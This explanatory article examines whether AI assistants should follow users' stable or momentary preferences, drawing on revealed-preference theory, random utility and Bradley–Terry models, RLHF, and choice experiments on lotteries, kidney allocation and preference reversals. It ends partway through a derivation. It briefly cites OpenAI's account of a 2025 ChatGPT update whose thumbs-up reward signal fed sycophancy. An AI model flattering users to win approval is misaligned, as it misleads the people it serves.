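# Should AI Assistants Serve a Person's Stable Preferences or Their Momentary Choices?

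## What is the difference between a stable preference and a momentary choice?

AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude learn how to answer partly from people's choices, such as which of two replies they pick, what they rate highly, and what they ask for. People choose differently from one occasion to the next, so developers have to decide how an assistant should handle conflicting choices. It can give people what they pick now, what it estimates they prefer across many occasions, or what it estimates they would want after thinking it over. These options sometimes call for different answers.

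Suppose a writer sends her drafts to an assistant most evenings. For months she has asked for blunt criticism. She complains when the comments are soft, and she usually cuts the paragraphs the assistant marks as weak. Tonight she pastes in a new chapter and asks only for praise.

Her request for praise is a momentary choice, which is something a person picks, asks for or rates highly on one occasion. Her taste for blunt criticism is a stable preference, the tendency behind a person's choices over many occasions. Researchers often model a stable preference as a probability distribution because a tendency allows exceptions, as it would if she asked for criticism on nineteen evenings out of twenty. Her considered preference is what she would want after reflection with the relevant information. What she has typed so far doesn't settle what that is. She might conclude that a night of encouragement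 gets chapters finished, or that praise has never done her any good.

The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets a demanding standard for this kind of reflection: thorough deliberation with "full pertinent information, in a calm mood" and no errors of reasoning. The encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out, from a person's actual preferences and circumstances, what they would prefer under those conditions. An assistant that can count the writer's requests still has to guess what the writer would prefer after such deliberation.

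*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, draws a similar distinction. It asks the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, and "background desiderata", the unstated standards that a reply should meet. These standards are the closest of the three to stable preferences. The document also asks the model to consider the user's long-term flourishing, and it accepts reliance on the assistant that the person "would endorse on reflection". The same passage warns the model against assuming too much about what users "really" want.

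### Reliable choices that a person regrets

A stable preference is not always wiser than the exceptions to it, because bad habits are stable too. Suppose a man scrolls on his phone in bed from eleven until one every night, and every morning wishes he had slept. His tendency to scroll is as steady as the writer's taste for criticism, and an assistant that learned from it would line up more videos at eleven. But his considered preference is to be asleep at that hour, and it is just as steady.

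Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the difference with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. Their mathematical model gives each user of an online platform an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and the forward-looking self decides whether to stay only when the item lacks that appeal. A platform could infer satisfaction from time spent if users had only the forward-looking self, but the impulsive self can keep them in long sessions from which they get very little. The platform can therefore misread users' behaviour even though, in the model, it aims only at their welfare. The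 model assumes that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's actual ones, which someone could dispute.

Not all late-night scrolling goes against the scroller's wishes. Psychologists use the term bedtime procrastination for putting off sleep without an outside reason, while expecting to be worse off for it. *The chain mediation effect of self-regulation and pre-sleep smartphone use* reports that over 60% of college students do this. *Why we postpone sleep* describes a qualitative study by Nauts and colleagues that found several motives. Some people lose track of time, some stay up on purpose to regain a little freedom at the end of the day, and some delay strategically, for example because they have insomnia and dread lying awake. Phone records could look the same for all three groups.

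Research on personalised assistants often fails to distinguish habit from endorsement. *EpiPersona* (2026), which presents a method for modelling individual users' preferences, defines a stable preference as one that reflects "enduring aspects of the user's persona, values, or identity" and carries over between conversations. The man's nightly scrolling is enduring, but it may not reflect his values. The method also has a language model infer a stable preference from a single choice between two replies, which is limited evidence, although the model can return nothing if the evidence is too thin.

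### Revealed preference

One tradition in economics makes much of this distinction look unnecessary. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy, to free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", a phrase Isaac quotes in lecture notes on the theory. If a shopper takes one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she took. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer.

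Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who has revealed a preference for x over y should not, on another occasion, reveal a preference for y over x. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes how Hendrik Houthakker also ruled out longer loops, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, and how Sydney Afriat asked in 1967 what an observer could conclude from a finite list of purchases and prices.

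A utility function u gives every basket a score. It fits the list if, whenever the shopper bought x, u(x) ≥ u(y) for every basket y that would have cost no more that day. The purchases are inconsistent if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y and the shopper, on some other day, buys y although x is strictly cheaper. Afriat proved that, excluding trivial functions such as the one that gives every basket the same score, a function that fits the list exists exactly when there is no such inconsistency.

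If a person passes this test, a single ranking fits all her choices, so her stable preferences and momentary choices don't conflict and an assistant can serve both. The writer fails even the weak axiom, because for months she chose criticism when she could have had praise, and tonight she did the reverse.

Checking for consistency doesn't help with the man who scrolls on his phone every night, though. His choices satisfy the axiom, and a utility function that ranks scrolling above sleep fits them all. Whether that function leaves anything out depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some economists take preferences to be nothing more than patterns in choice. On their view, his morning regret is at most one more piece of behaviour. Mentalists such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman hold that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions.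 An assistant that always gives the man what he chooses can miss what he prefers only if the mentalists are right.

A person can also break an axiom without making a mistake. In the encyclopedia's example, a guest stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. His choices between tea and going home conflict, but both are sensible because he learned something about his friend from the second offer.

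### Four reasons why choices differ

The writer's request could likewise have an ordinary explanation. The four main possibilities are random error, a change of circumstances, a conflict between what she wants now and what she wants later, and a real change of mind. It matters which one applies because they often call for different responses.

People misread, press the wrong button, answer when they are tired, and choose almost at random between options they like about equally. If that is all that lies behind an unusual request, the request carries little information about what the person prefers. The assistant should give it little weight against months of other requests and expect the next day's requests to look normal. This explanation fits a stray thumbs-up on a phone better than a request typed out in a full sentence.

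Or perhaps she wants praise because a publisher turned her book down this afternoon. She would ask for it after any rejection, so her preference is stable but conditional. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence that hunger and arousal alter people's impatience and their attitude to risk. *Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "situational" for preferences that depend on context, such as a liking for light food at home and strong flavours in restaurants. Averaging reduces random error, but here it would recommend a moderately spicy dinner in both places, which suits neither. The assistant has to find out which situation applies, and ask if it cannot tell.

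Models seldom ask users which of two conflicting preferences to follow. Gao and colleagues gave five large language models vague requests on which two of a user's situational preferences conflicted. GLM-4.6 asked most often, seeking clarification in 12% of cases, and in 7% when it had a longer history to read. All five models most often picked one preference without comment. The users were synthetic, and GLM-4.6 both wrote their conversations and graded the answers, so there is little reason to trust its lead. The finding that all five seldom asked is better supported, because when a different model regraded a sample of these cases, the two graders' scores were within one point of each other on a 0-to-5 scale 93% of the time.

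The writer may also want two things at once. Kanwal and Tran describe layered preferences, in which a want for comfort or relief exists alongside practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and broad values, and these layers can conflict. She may choose comfort tonight and still want to write better. Preferences can also change as a reward gets closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. If he still favors immediate apples when day 50 arrives, he will take the one apple instead of waiting for two. Economists call the extra weight on immediate rewards present bias. Even if the assistant knew exactly what the writer wants now and what she will want tomorrow, it would still have to decide which to serve, or get her to decide beforehand.

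Finally, she may have changed her mind for good. Some lasting changes come from a change in belief. A person who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities, for example, loses the reason to buy fluoride toothpaste. Others are changes in what a person values, as when somebody tires of one mustard and comes to prefer another. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, together with changes in prices and information, could explain even addiction and fashion, though according to the encyclopedia such an account may not cover every case. If the writer now cares more about enjoying her evenings than about getting published, her old requests are out of date, and an assistant that averages over all her requests will keep giving her the kind of criticism she wanted last spring. It should give more weight to her recent requests. If she changed her mind because of something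 false she read about criticism, it should also tell her that it was false.

One evening's request fits all of these explanations, but later evenings help tell them apart. An error should disappear when the question comes up again, a preference tied to rejections will return with the next rejection, and a change of mind will last. If the assistant asks her tonight how it should handle next week's chapter and she answers "be brutal", then what she wants now conflicts with what she wants for later.

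### Where an assistant gets its evidence

Much of what an assistant picks up about people's preferences comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from a language model that can already follow a user's questions. The rest goes in three steps:

1. People compare outputs. An annotator, a person who judges outputs to produce training data, sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one.
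2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such judgments to give any reply a score. It usually does so with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability of choice.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Developers now combine RLHF with other training, including training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but Lambert still treats RLHF as central to the stage that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

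The second step again relies on Samuelson's assumption. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the method as converting noisy comparisons into a latent utility function, a hidden scale of value behind the choices. Those comparisons are momentary choices made by annotators, and the method need not use the writer's months of requests. It also doesn't specify whether approval should count at the moment of the click or a year later. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for well-being, lists that time horizon among the questions that preference learning leaves open.

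Users' product ratings and usage patterns are also momentary choices, pooled across many people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal. The company also tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

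Personal memory, by contrast, saves notes about one user and gives them to the model in later conversations, with no retraining. Such a note comes closer to recording a stable preference, since it concerns one person and it lasts, but it can also affect answers on unrelated matters. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests models on twenty choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. With neutral notes in memory, the models named an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. With a saved preference for short answers, the figure rose to 38% for a Gemini model and 33% for a DeepSeek model, while the other three ranged from 3% to 15%. A momentary request can have the same effect. The model that scored 3% with the saved preference rose to 30% when the user asked it to keep things simple.

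## How do random utility models turn inconsistent choices into a preference?

The writer who usually asks for blunt criticism and tonight asks for praise breaks Samuelson's consistency condition, so no single ranking fits all her choices. Random utility models can still describe her choices by splitting the value of each option into a fixed part, which represents her stable preference, and a part that varies by occasion, which accounts for the exceptions. Such a model gives each choice a probability, so one unusual evening doesn't contradict it. The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models rely on, is a random utility model.

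Psychologists and economists developed these models because they kept finding in experiments that many people gave different answers when asked the same question more than once.

### How often people change their answers

In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, then a doctoral student in psychology, ran an early experiment of this kind at Harvard, using real money. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes how ten undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen played a form of poker dice. The experimenters displayed a hand, told the player the odds of beating it, and offered a prize of between 2.5 cents and $5.07. A player who took the bet and lost paid 5 cents. The same bets came up repeatedly, and players accepted some bets on one occasion and refused them on another.

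Mosteller and Nogee used these contradictions as data. They treated a player as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time, and they used several such bets to work out how much he valued different sums of money. This worked for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic.

Many later experiments follow a pattern that John Hey and Chris Orme set in 1994 (described in Wilcox, 2024, *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*). Participants choose between two lotteries at a time. At the end, one of their choices is drawn at random, and they play that lottery for money. Since only one choice is played, they have no reason to balance safe bets with risky ones. When the same pairs reappear soon after, people commonly switch their choice on 15% to 30% of them.

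In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between the lotteries in ten pairs. Each pair came up three times, far apart and without warning. In a new condition, seven of the pairs later came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students switched their choice at least once, and 71% still did when the repeats came in a row.

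Almost all the switching happened on four pairs in which neither lottery was clearly better. In one of them, the first lottery paid 38 tokens three times out of four and 77 tokens otherwise, while the second paid 16 or 94 tokens with equal chances. A token was worth five cents. On each pair with an obvious winner, at most 6% of the students switched.

The 90% figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because it counts everyone who switched even once. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that students in the same data gave the same answer all three times in more than 78% of cases. The students could have had fairly clear favourites in the hard pairs and still produced the 90% figure. Suppose every student had a favourite in each hard pair and picked it 80% of the time. The chance of three identical answers would be 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so 48%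 of the students would switch on any given hard pair, and 1 − 0.52⁴, or 93%, would switch on at least one of the four. Agranov and Ortoleva found 39% to 51% on the individual pairs and 90% overall.

Higher stakes did not make people noticeably more consistent. When Agranov and Ortoleva multiplied the payments by ten and asked 26 Caltech students a single hard question three times in a row, half switched answers. In another test, 42% of 57 students switched when choosing between $13 for each of three people and an unequal split that paid the chooser $17 and the other two $27 and $1.

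### Who should get the kidney?

People might be steadier about a life-and-death decision, even a hypothetical one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) showed participants pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Each participant had up to five online sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. People who drop out or stop paying attention are probably less consistent than those who stay, so the study may understate how much people's choices vary.

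Each session contained 60 pairs. Six of these were the same in every session and appeared twice each time, with the patients and their attributes in a new order so that participants would not recognise them. The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* lists all six. One of the hardest asks participants to choose between these two patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 |
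| Years of life gained | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after the transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly every attribute favoured the same patient, and changed their answers more often when the attributes were split between the two.

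Keswani and colleagues measured stability in two ways. One was response stability. When a person saw the same pair of patients several times, this was the share of times they chose the patient they picked most often. Someone who picked Patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5.

Model stability measures how consistently a person weighs the attributes from one session to another. For each session, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the person's 60 answers. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices on 10,000 new pairs. The score is the models' agreement beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

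The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | How they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied on few attributes, and on fewer as the sessions went on |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Began with more attributes, then narrowed them down |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Weighed many attributes throughout |
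| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Weighed many attributes and kept changing how much each one counted |

Splitting at the median puts about half the participants on the less steady side of each measure, however consistent they are, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. The changes over time are more informative. People who came to rely on fewer attributes may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices which explanation was right.

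Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of one person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher for people who were less steady on both measures than for those who were steadier on both. The difference was 5 points for a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors than the small network in all four groups.

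Some of this gap is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict a choice that is partly random. In a second test, which is better at detecting real change, the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For the group that was less steady on both measures, errors grew significantly with time in three of the four tests. If those people's choices had varied randomly around fixed preferences, the errors would not have grown. Their priorities may have changed, or their attention may have declined over the sessions.

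### From choice frequencies to scores

The idea behind random utility models comes from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who in 1927 proposed a way to measure sensations by asking someone to compare the same stimuli many times, for example to say which of two lights is brighter. The person's answers vary because of errors, distraction and changes in sensitivity. Thurstone ranked the lights by how often the person judged each one brighter. He modelled each answer as a comparison between two sensations that vary from moment to moment, with the person choosing whichever is stronger at the time.

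The same idea works for preferences. Suppose an assistant prepares a news briefing every morning in a detailed version, A, and a short version, B, and a reader picks one. On a given morning, each version has a value to her:

U(A) = s(A) + ε(A)

U(B) = s(B) + ε(B)

Here s is a fixed score and ε is noise, which takes a new value each morning. She picks A whenever U(A) is larger than U(B). The noise often reverses the order of the two fixed scores when they are close, but rarely when they are far apart.

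An exact formula requires an assumption about how the noise is distributed. Thurstone used the bell-shaped normal distribution. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce started from the choice probabilities instead. He gave each option a positive value v and set the probability of choosing A over B to v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had used the same form in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden made random utility a standard tool of applied economics. He assumed the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which gives the same formula as Luce's.

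Let d be the score gap, s(A) − s(B). A Gumbel variable falls below any value x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

1. Suppose the noise on A happens to be x. The reader picks A if the noise on B is less than x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−x−d)).
2. Average over all the values that x could take, weighting each by its Gumbel density, e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)). The probability of choosing A is the integral of e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)) · exp(−e^(−x−d)) over all x.
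3. Substitute t = e^(−x). The integral becomes that of exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) for t from 0 to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, a logistic function of the score gap. It matches Luce's if v = e^s. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses the same reasoning for reward models, with A and B as two answers to one prompt.

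Running the formula backwards turns a frequency into a preference. If p is the probability that the reader picks A, the score gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). Someone who picks the detailed briefing 70% of the time has a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. The writer who asks for criticism on 19 evenings out of 20 has a gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94.

Inconsistent choices contain information about the strength of a preference that consistent ones lack. A reader who always picks A over B reveals that she prefers A, but her score gap has no finite estimate, because ln(1 / 0) is infinite. Her preference could be moderate or overwhelming. If she sometimes picks B, her choices show how close the two scores are, at least relative to the noise.

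The scores also predict choices nobody has observed. Suppose the reader picks A over B 70% of the time, and B over a third version, C, 70% of the time. The two score gaps add up to 1.69, so she should pick A over C about 84% of the time. If she picks A only 60% of the time, one score per version doesn't describe her choices well.

Researchers usually have many different comparisons rather than neat frequencies, so they look for the scores that would make the observed choices most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. Estimates from only a few choices are imprecise. If the reader has picked A on seven mornings out of ten, an approximate 95% confidence interval for her underlying rate runs from 38% to 90%. With 70 mornings out of 100, it runs from 60% to 78%.

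The formula also predicts more switching when scores are close, which fits the experiments. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's scores from pairs that appeared only once, then found more switching on the repeated pairs whose scores were closer. They present this as evidence that instability is more than random noise, but a random utility model with fixed scores and only random noise predicts the same pattern.

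### Predicting the next choice

The reader picks the detailed briefing, A, 70% of the time, so an assistant that always prepares A matches her choice 70% of the time. If it instead prepares A on a random 70% of mornings and B on the other 30%, it copies her proportions but matches her choice only 58% of the time, because the assistant and the reader agree on A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

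To match as many of her choices as possible, an assistant that knows only how often she chooses each option should always prepare her favourite. Copying her proportions does worse because the assistant's exceptions seldom fall on the same mornings as hers.

The same calculation gives her test–retest agreement, the share of repeated questions that she answers the same way both times. If her two answers are independent and she picks A with probability p, she picks A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)², so her test–retest agreement is p² + (1 − p)².

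| How often she picks A | Score gap | Match if the assistant always offers A | Match if it copies her proportions, and her agreement with herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 98% |

An assistant that always offers this reader A predicts her choice correctly 70% of the time, whereas her own previous answer predicts it 58% of the time. The assistant cannot do better without knowing something about the particular morning, though 70% could be a poor result for a very consistent person.

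This makes prediction scores hard to judge on their own. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 thirteen lottery choices from each of 267 people and had it predict thirteen more. It got 74% right. With a written description of the person's preferences instead, it got 71% right, which it could match using only two past choices. People switch their answers on hard lotteries, so no predictor could have got everything right. Ellis and Huang did not repeat the later questions to measure how often people's answers changed, so 74% could be close to the highest achievable score or well below it.

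The table also helps compare experiments that measure inconsistency differently. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer up to 20% of the time. The lottery figures, which reach 30%, measure how often two answers to the same question differ. If everyone departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, two answers to the same question would differ 32% of the time, slightly more than the highest lottery figure.

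All this assumes that one answer doesn't affect the next. Wilcox tested part of that assumption by showing 204 people twelve pairs of lotteries twice each, fifty pairs apart. The pair just before the repeated one made its risky lottery attractive one time and its safe lottery attractive the other. The choice people had just made had no detectable effect on their next one.

However, the test also assumed that people were not influenced by what they had chosen fifty pairs earlier. This assumption matters more for test–retest agreement. People who remember an answer and want to be consistent will agree with themselves more often than the formula predicts, while those who alternate on purpose will agree less often, perhaps less than half the time. Agreement below 50% is a warning sign, because independent choices with a fixed probability can produce it only by chance.

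### What a score can hide

If the reader's score gap doubles from 0.85 to 1.70 and the noise doubles too, she still picks the detailed briefing 70% of the time. With d as the score gap and q as the size of the noise, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/q)), which depends only on the ratio of d to q. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) shows that this ratio can be inferred from choices between two replies, but d and q can't be inferred separately.

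Two readers who both pick A 70% of the time may differ greatly in how strongly they prefer it. One might care a great deal about detail but choose in a hurry, while the other might read both headings carefully and have only a slight preference. If they share one briefing with a third person who wants the short version, their choice frequencies don't show who would be more disappointed. Adding the same amount to every score also leaves the model's predicted choices unchanged, so the model can't be used to determine whether a reader likes both versions or can barely stand them.

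Separating the preference from the noise takes extra information or an extra assumption. Liu and colleagues let the noise vary with annotators' background and expertise, but they have to fix part of that relationship in advance. Khorasani and colleagues use ratings of how much better one reply is than the other. With enough comparisons for the same prompt, known differences in strength of preference could determine the noise. But most prompts in their data have only one pair of replies, so they estimate the noise from patterns across prompts, and they warn that the result may not measure noise in people's judgments. Asking the hurried reader how much she cares would help, though people may also differ in how they use a rating scale.

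An overall frequency can also combine two opposite preferences. A reader might pick a detailed briefing over a short one 90% of the time when she is rested and 10% of the time when she is tired. If she is tired half the time, she picks the detailed one on 50% of mornings overall. A Bradley–Terry model with one score per version gives her a score gap of zero, as if she didn't care which version she got. Her gap is actually 2.20 in favour of the detailed version when she is rested and 2.20 in favour of the short one when she is tired.

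An assistant that knows only her average will match her half the time, whichever option it chooses. One that knows how she slept can match her 90% of the time. The reader who picks A 70% of the time could be the same kind of person, picking A 90% of the time when rested and 10% when not, but rested on three mornings out of four (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70). In that case, the assistant would be wrong to treat 70% as the limit on how often it can match the reader's choices.

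Repeating the question soon afterwards can reveal the difference. This reader's two answers should agree 82% of the time if she chooses twice on the same morning, because her state doesn't change, but only 18% of the time if she chooses once when rested and once when tired. Someone who really is indifferent would give the same answer twice half the time in either case.

Developers can include sleep, mood, time of day or anything else they can observe in the model, and score each option differently in each situation. The random utility framework allows this, but it doesn't determine which circumstances matter. A model that uses only the writer's last twenty evenings will give a 95% chance that she wants criticism tonight, even though she has just asked for praise. Developers have to include her request as information about tonight, and someone has to decide how much it should count.

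A frequency can also hide differences between people. If seven annotators always prefer A and three always prefer B, the pooled figure is 70% for A even though each of them is consistent. Always offering A would then be wrong for the same three people every time. Annotators also sometimes contradict themselves when they rate the same pair twice, but preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, so a reward model trained on them is unlikely to distinguish this inconsistency from disagreement between annotators.

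### Error, shifting taste or deliberate variety

The formula works equally well whether ε stands for a mistake, a mood or a decision to have something different for once, but an assistant should respond differently to each, as with the writer's request for praise.

More data will help the model estimate a person's preference despite errors in their choices, provided the errors don't lean one way, as they can when the wording of a question favours one answer. When a person varies their choices deliberately, though, the exceptions are part of what they want. A reader who likes some variety may be pleased with a random 70:30 mix of two briefings, even though it would match her choice on a given day less often than always giving her the one she usually picks.

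Agranov and Ortoleva repeated questions three times in a row to separate these explanations. A mood should last for three consecutive questions, and someone who has just worked out an answer needn't work it out again. So if moods or errors explain switching, it should mostly disappear when the repeats come in a row. It did for 23% of the students, who switched only when the repeats were far apart. But 61% switched in both conditions, and they took little time to reconsider. On hard pairs, the median answer took seven seconds the first time and two seconds for each repeat.

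Of the 52 students who switched their choice when a question was repeated in a row, and whose questionnaires the coders agreed on, 79% wrote that they had switched on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. One explained that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". Another 12% said they had changed their minds. At some point in the experiment, 29% of the students gave up a token to let a simulated coin toss decide for them.

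Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people want to randomise when they have an obvious opportunity, but they doubt that this explains ordinary inconsistency. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, the average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones. A model of random error would also predict the most switching in the hard pairs, because their payoffs were closer. Telling students that a question will come up three times in a row may also suggest that they should vary their answers. And a person's sense of what a lottery is worth may fluctuate within seconds, and errors would then occur even in consecutive repeats. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data cannot rule out a version of random utility in which the noise changes with every question.

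Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested whether people switch between options because they want a mixture of them. They gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each and not in a row. The students were inconsistent on 18.8% of the pairs, and more often when the lotteries' estimated values were close. The researchers then let them choose a mixture openly, by picking an urn that would give them the first lottery with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the students had been switching to create a mixture they liked, the urns they picked should have matched the proportions of their earlier choices. The data did not fit this prediction. In a separate experiment with 221 people, participants took a coin toss that cost money only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never took one.

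So error near indifference is the better explanation for most switching between lotteries when the repeats are spread out. But deliberate variety isn't rare. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), most participants chose to randomise in most of the questions when explicitly given the option, including over wide ranges of payoffs.

Everyday use of an assistant often resembles the condition in which people know they will face the choice again. Someone who asks for dinner ideas or music knows there will be another dinner and another song. She also has a reason to want variety that someone choosing between lotteries lacks, because she eats every dinner, whereas only one of the lotteries pays out. A person who has curry 70% of the time and pasta 30% of the time may be getting exactly what she wants, and an assistant that suggests curry every night will predict her choices well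 at first but annoy her within days.

The order of her choices can help distinguish errors from a desire for variety. Errors should be scattered, whereas someone who wants variety will tend to choose pasta after several curries. But an assistant may need many choices to see the pattern, and several explanations can apply to the same person. After up to five sessions with each participant, Keswani and colleagues still found it difficult to say why a particular person had changed their answers about the kidney. They recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices.

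## Do preference reversals show that there is no stable preference to find?

A random utility model allows a person's choices to vary around fixed scores, but it assumes that the scores don't depend on how the person is asked. Around 1970, psychologists found simple bets for which this assumption fails. Many people chose one bet over another, then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. This pattern is a preference reversal, in which people systematically favour a different option when only the way of asking changes.

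Developers of AI assistants can also ask for preferences in different ways, by having annotators score replies one at a time or pick the better of two. If the reply with the higher score isn't the one annotators pick, collecting more answers won't show which reply people prefer, and there may be no stable preference for an assistant to learn.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as these:

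| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | Lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | Lose $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Choices and prices combined as follows:

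| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students priced the long shot higher 83% of the time after choosing the safe bet, but priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time after choosing the long shot. They also didn't seem indifferent when they chose. On average, they rated the strength of their preference for the chosen bet at about 3 on a four-point scale, whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

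These students never played the bets, so they might not have thought hard about them. In a third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 14 students careful individual instructions, let them practise, and paid them what they won playing the bets on a roulette wheel. The students went through the bets three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, and priced the safe bet higher in 11% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot.

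Economists were sceptical of preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They expected the reversals to shrink or vanish under stronger incentives and stricter controls, but the reversals persisted. Many later experiments reproduced them easily, according to Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*.

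### Why random error is not enough

People make mistakes both when they choose and when they set prices, so some contradictions are inevitable. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what the results would look like if there were nothing else behind them. Let p be the probability that a student really prefers the safe bet, r the chance of an error in choosing, and s the chance of an error in pricing. A student can choose the safe bet and price the long shot higher in two ways: by preferring the safe bet and making an error only in the price, or by preferring the long shot and making an error only in the choice. The probability of this contradiction is

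p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

The opposite contradiction, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, has probability

pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

The difference between them is (2p − 1)(s − r). This is zero if errors are equally common in both tasks, or if students are equally likely to prefer either bet, so the contradictions should then be equally common in both directions.

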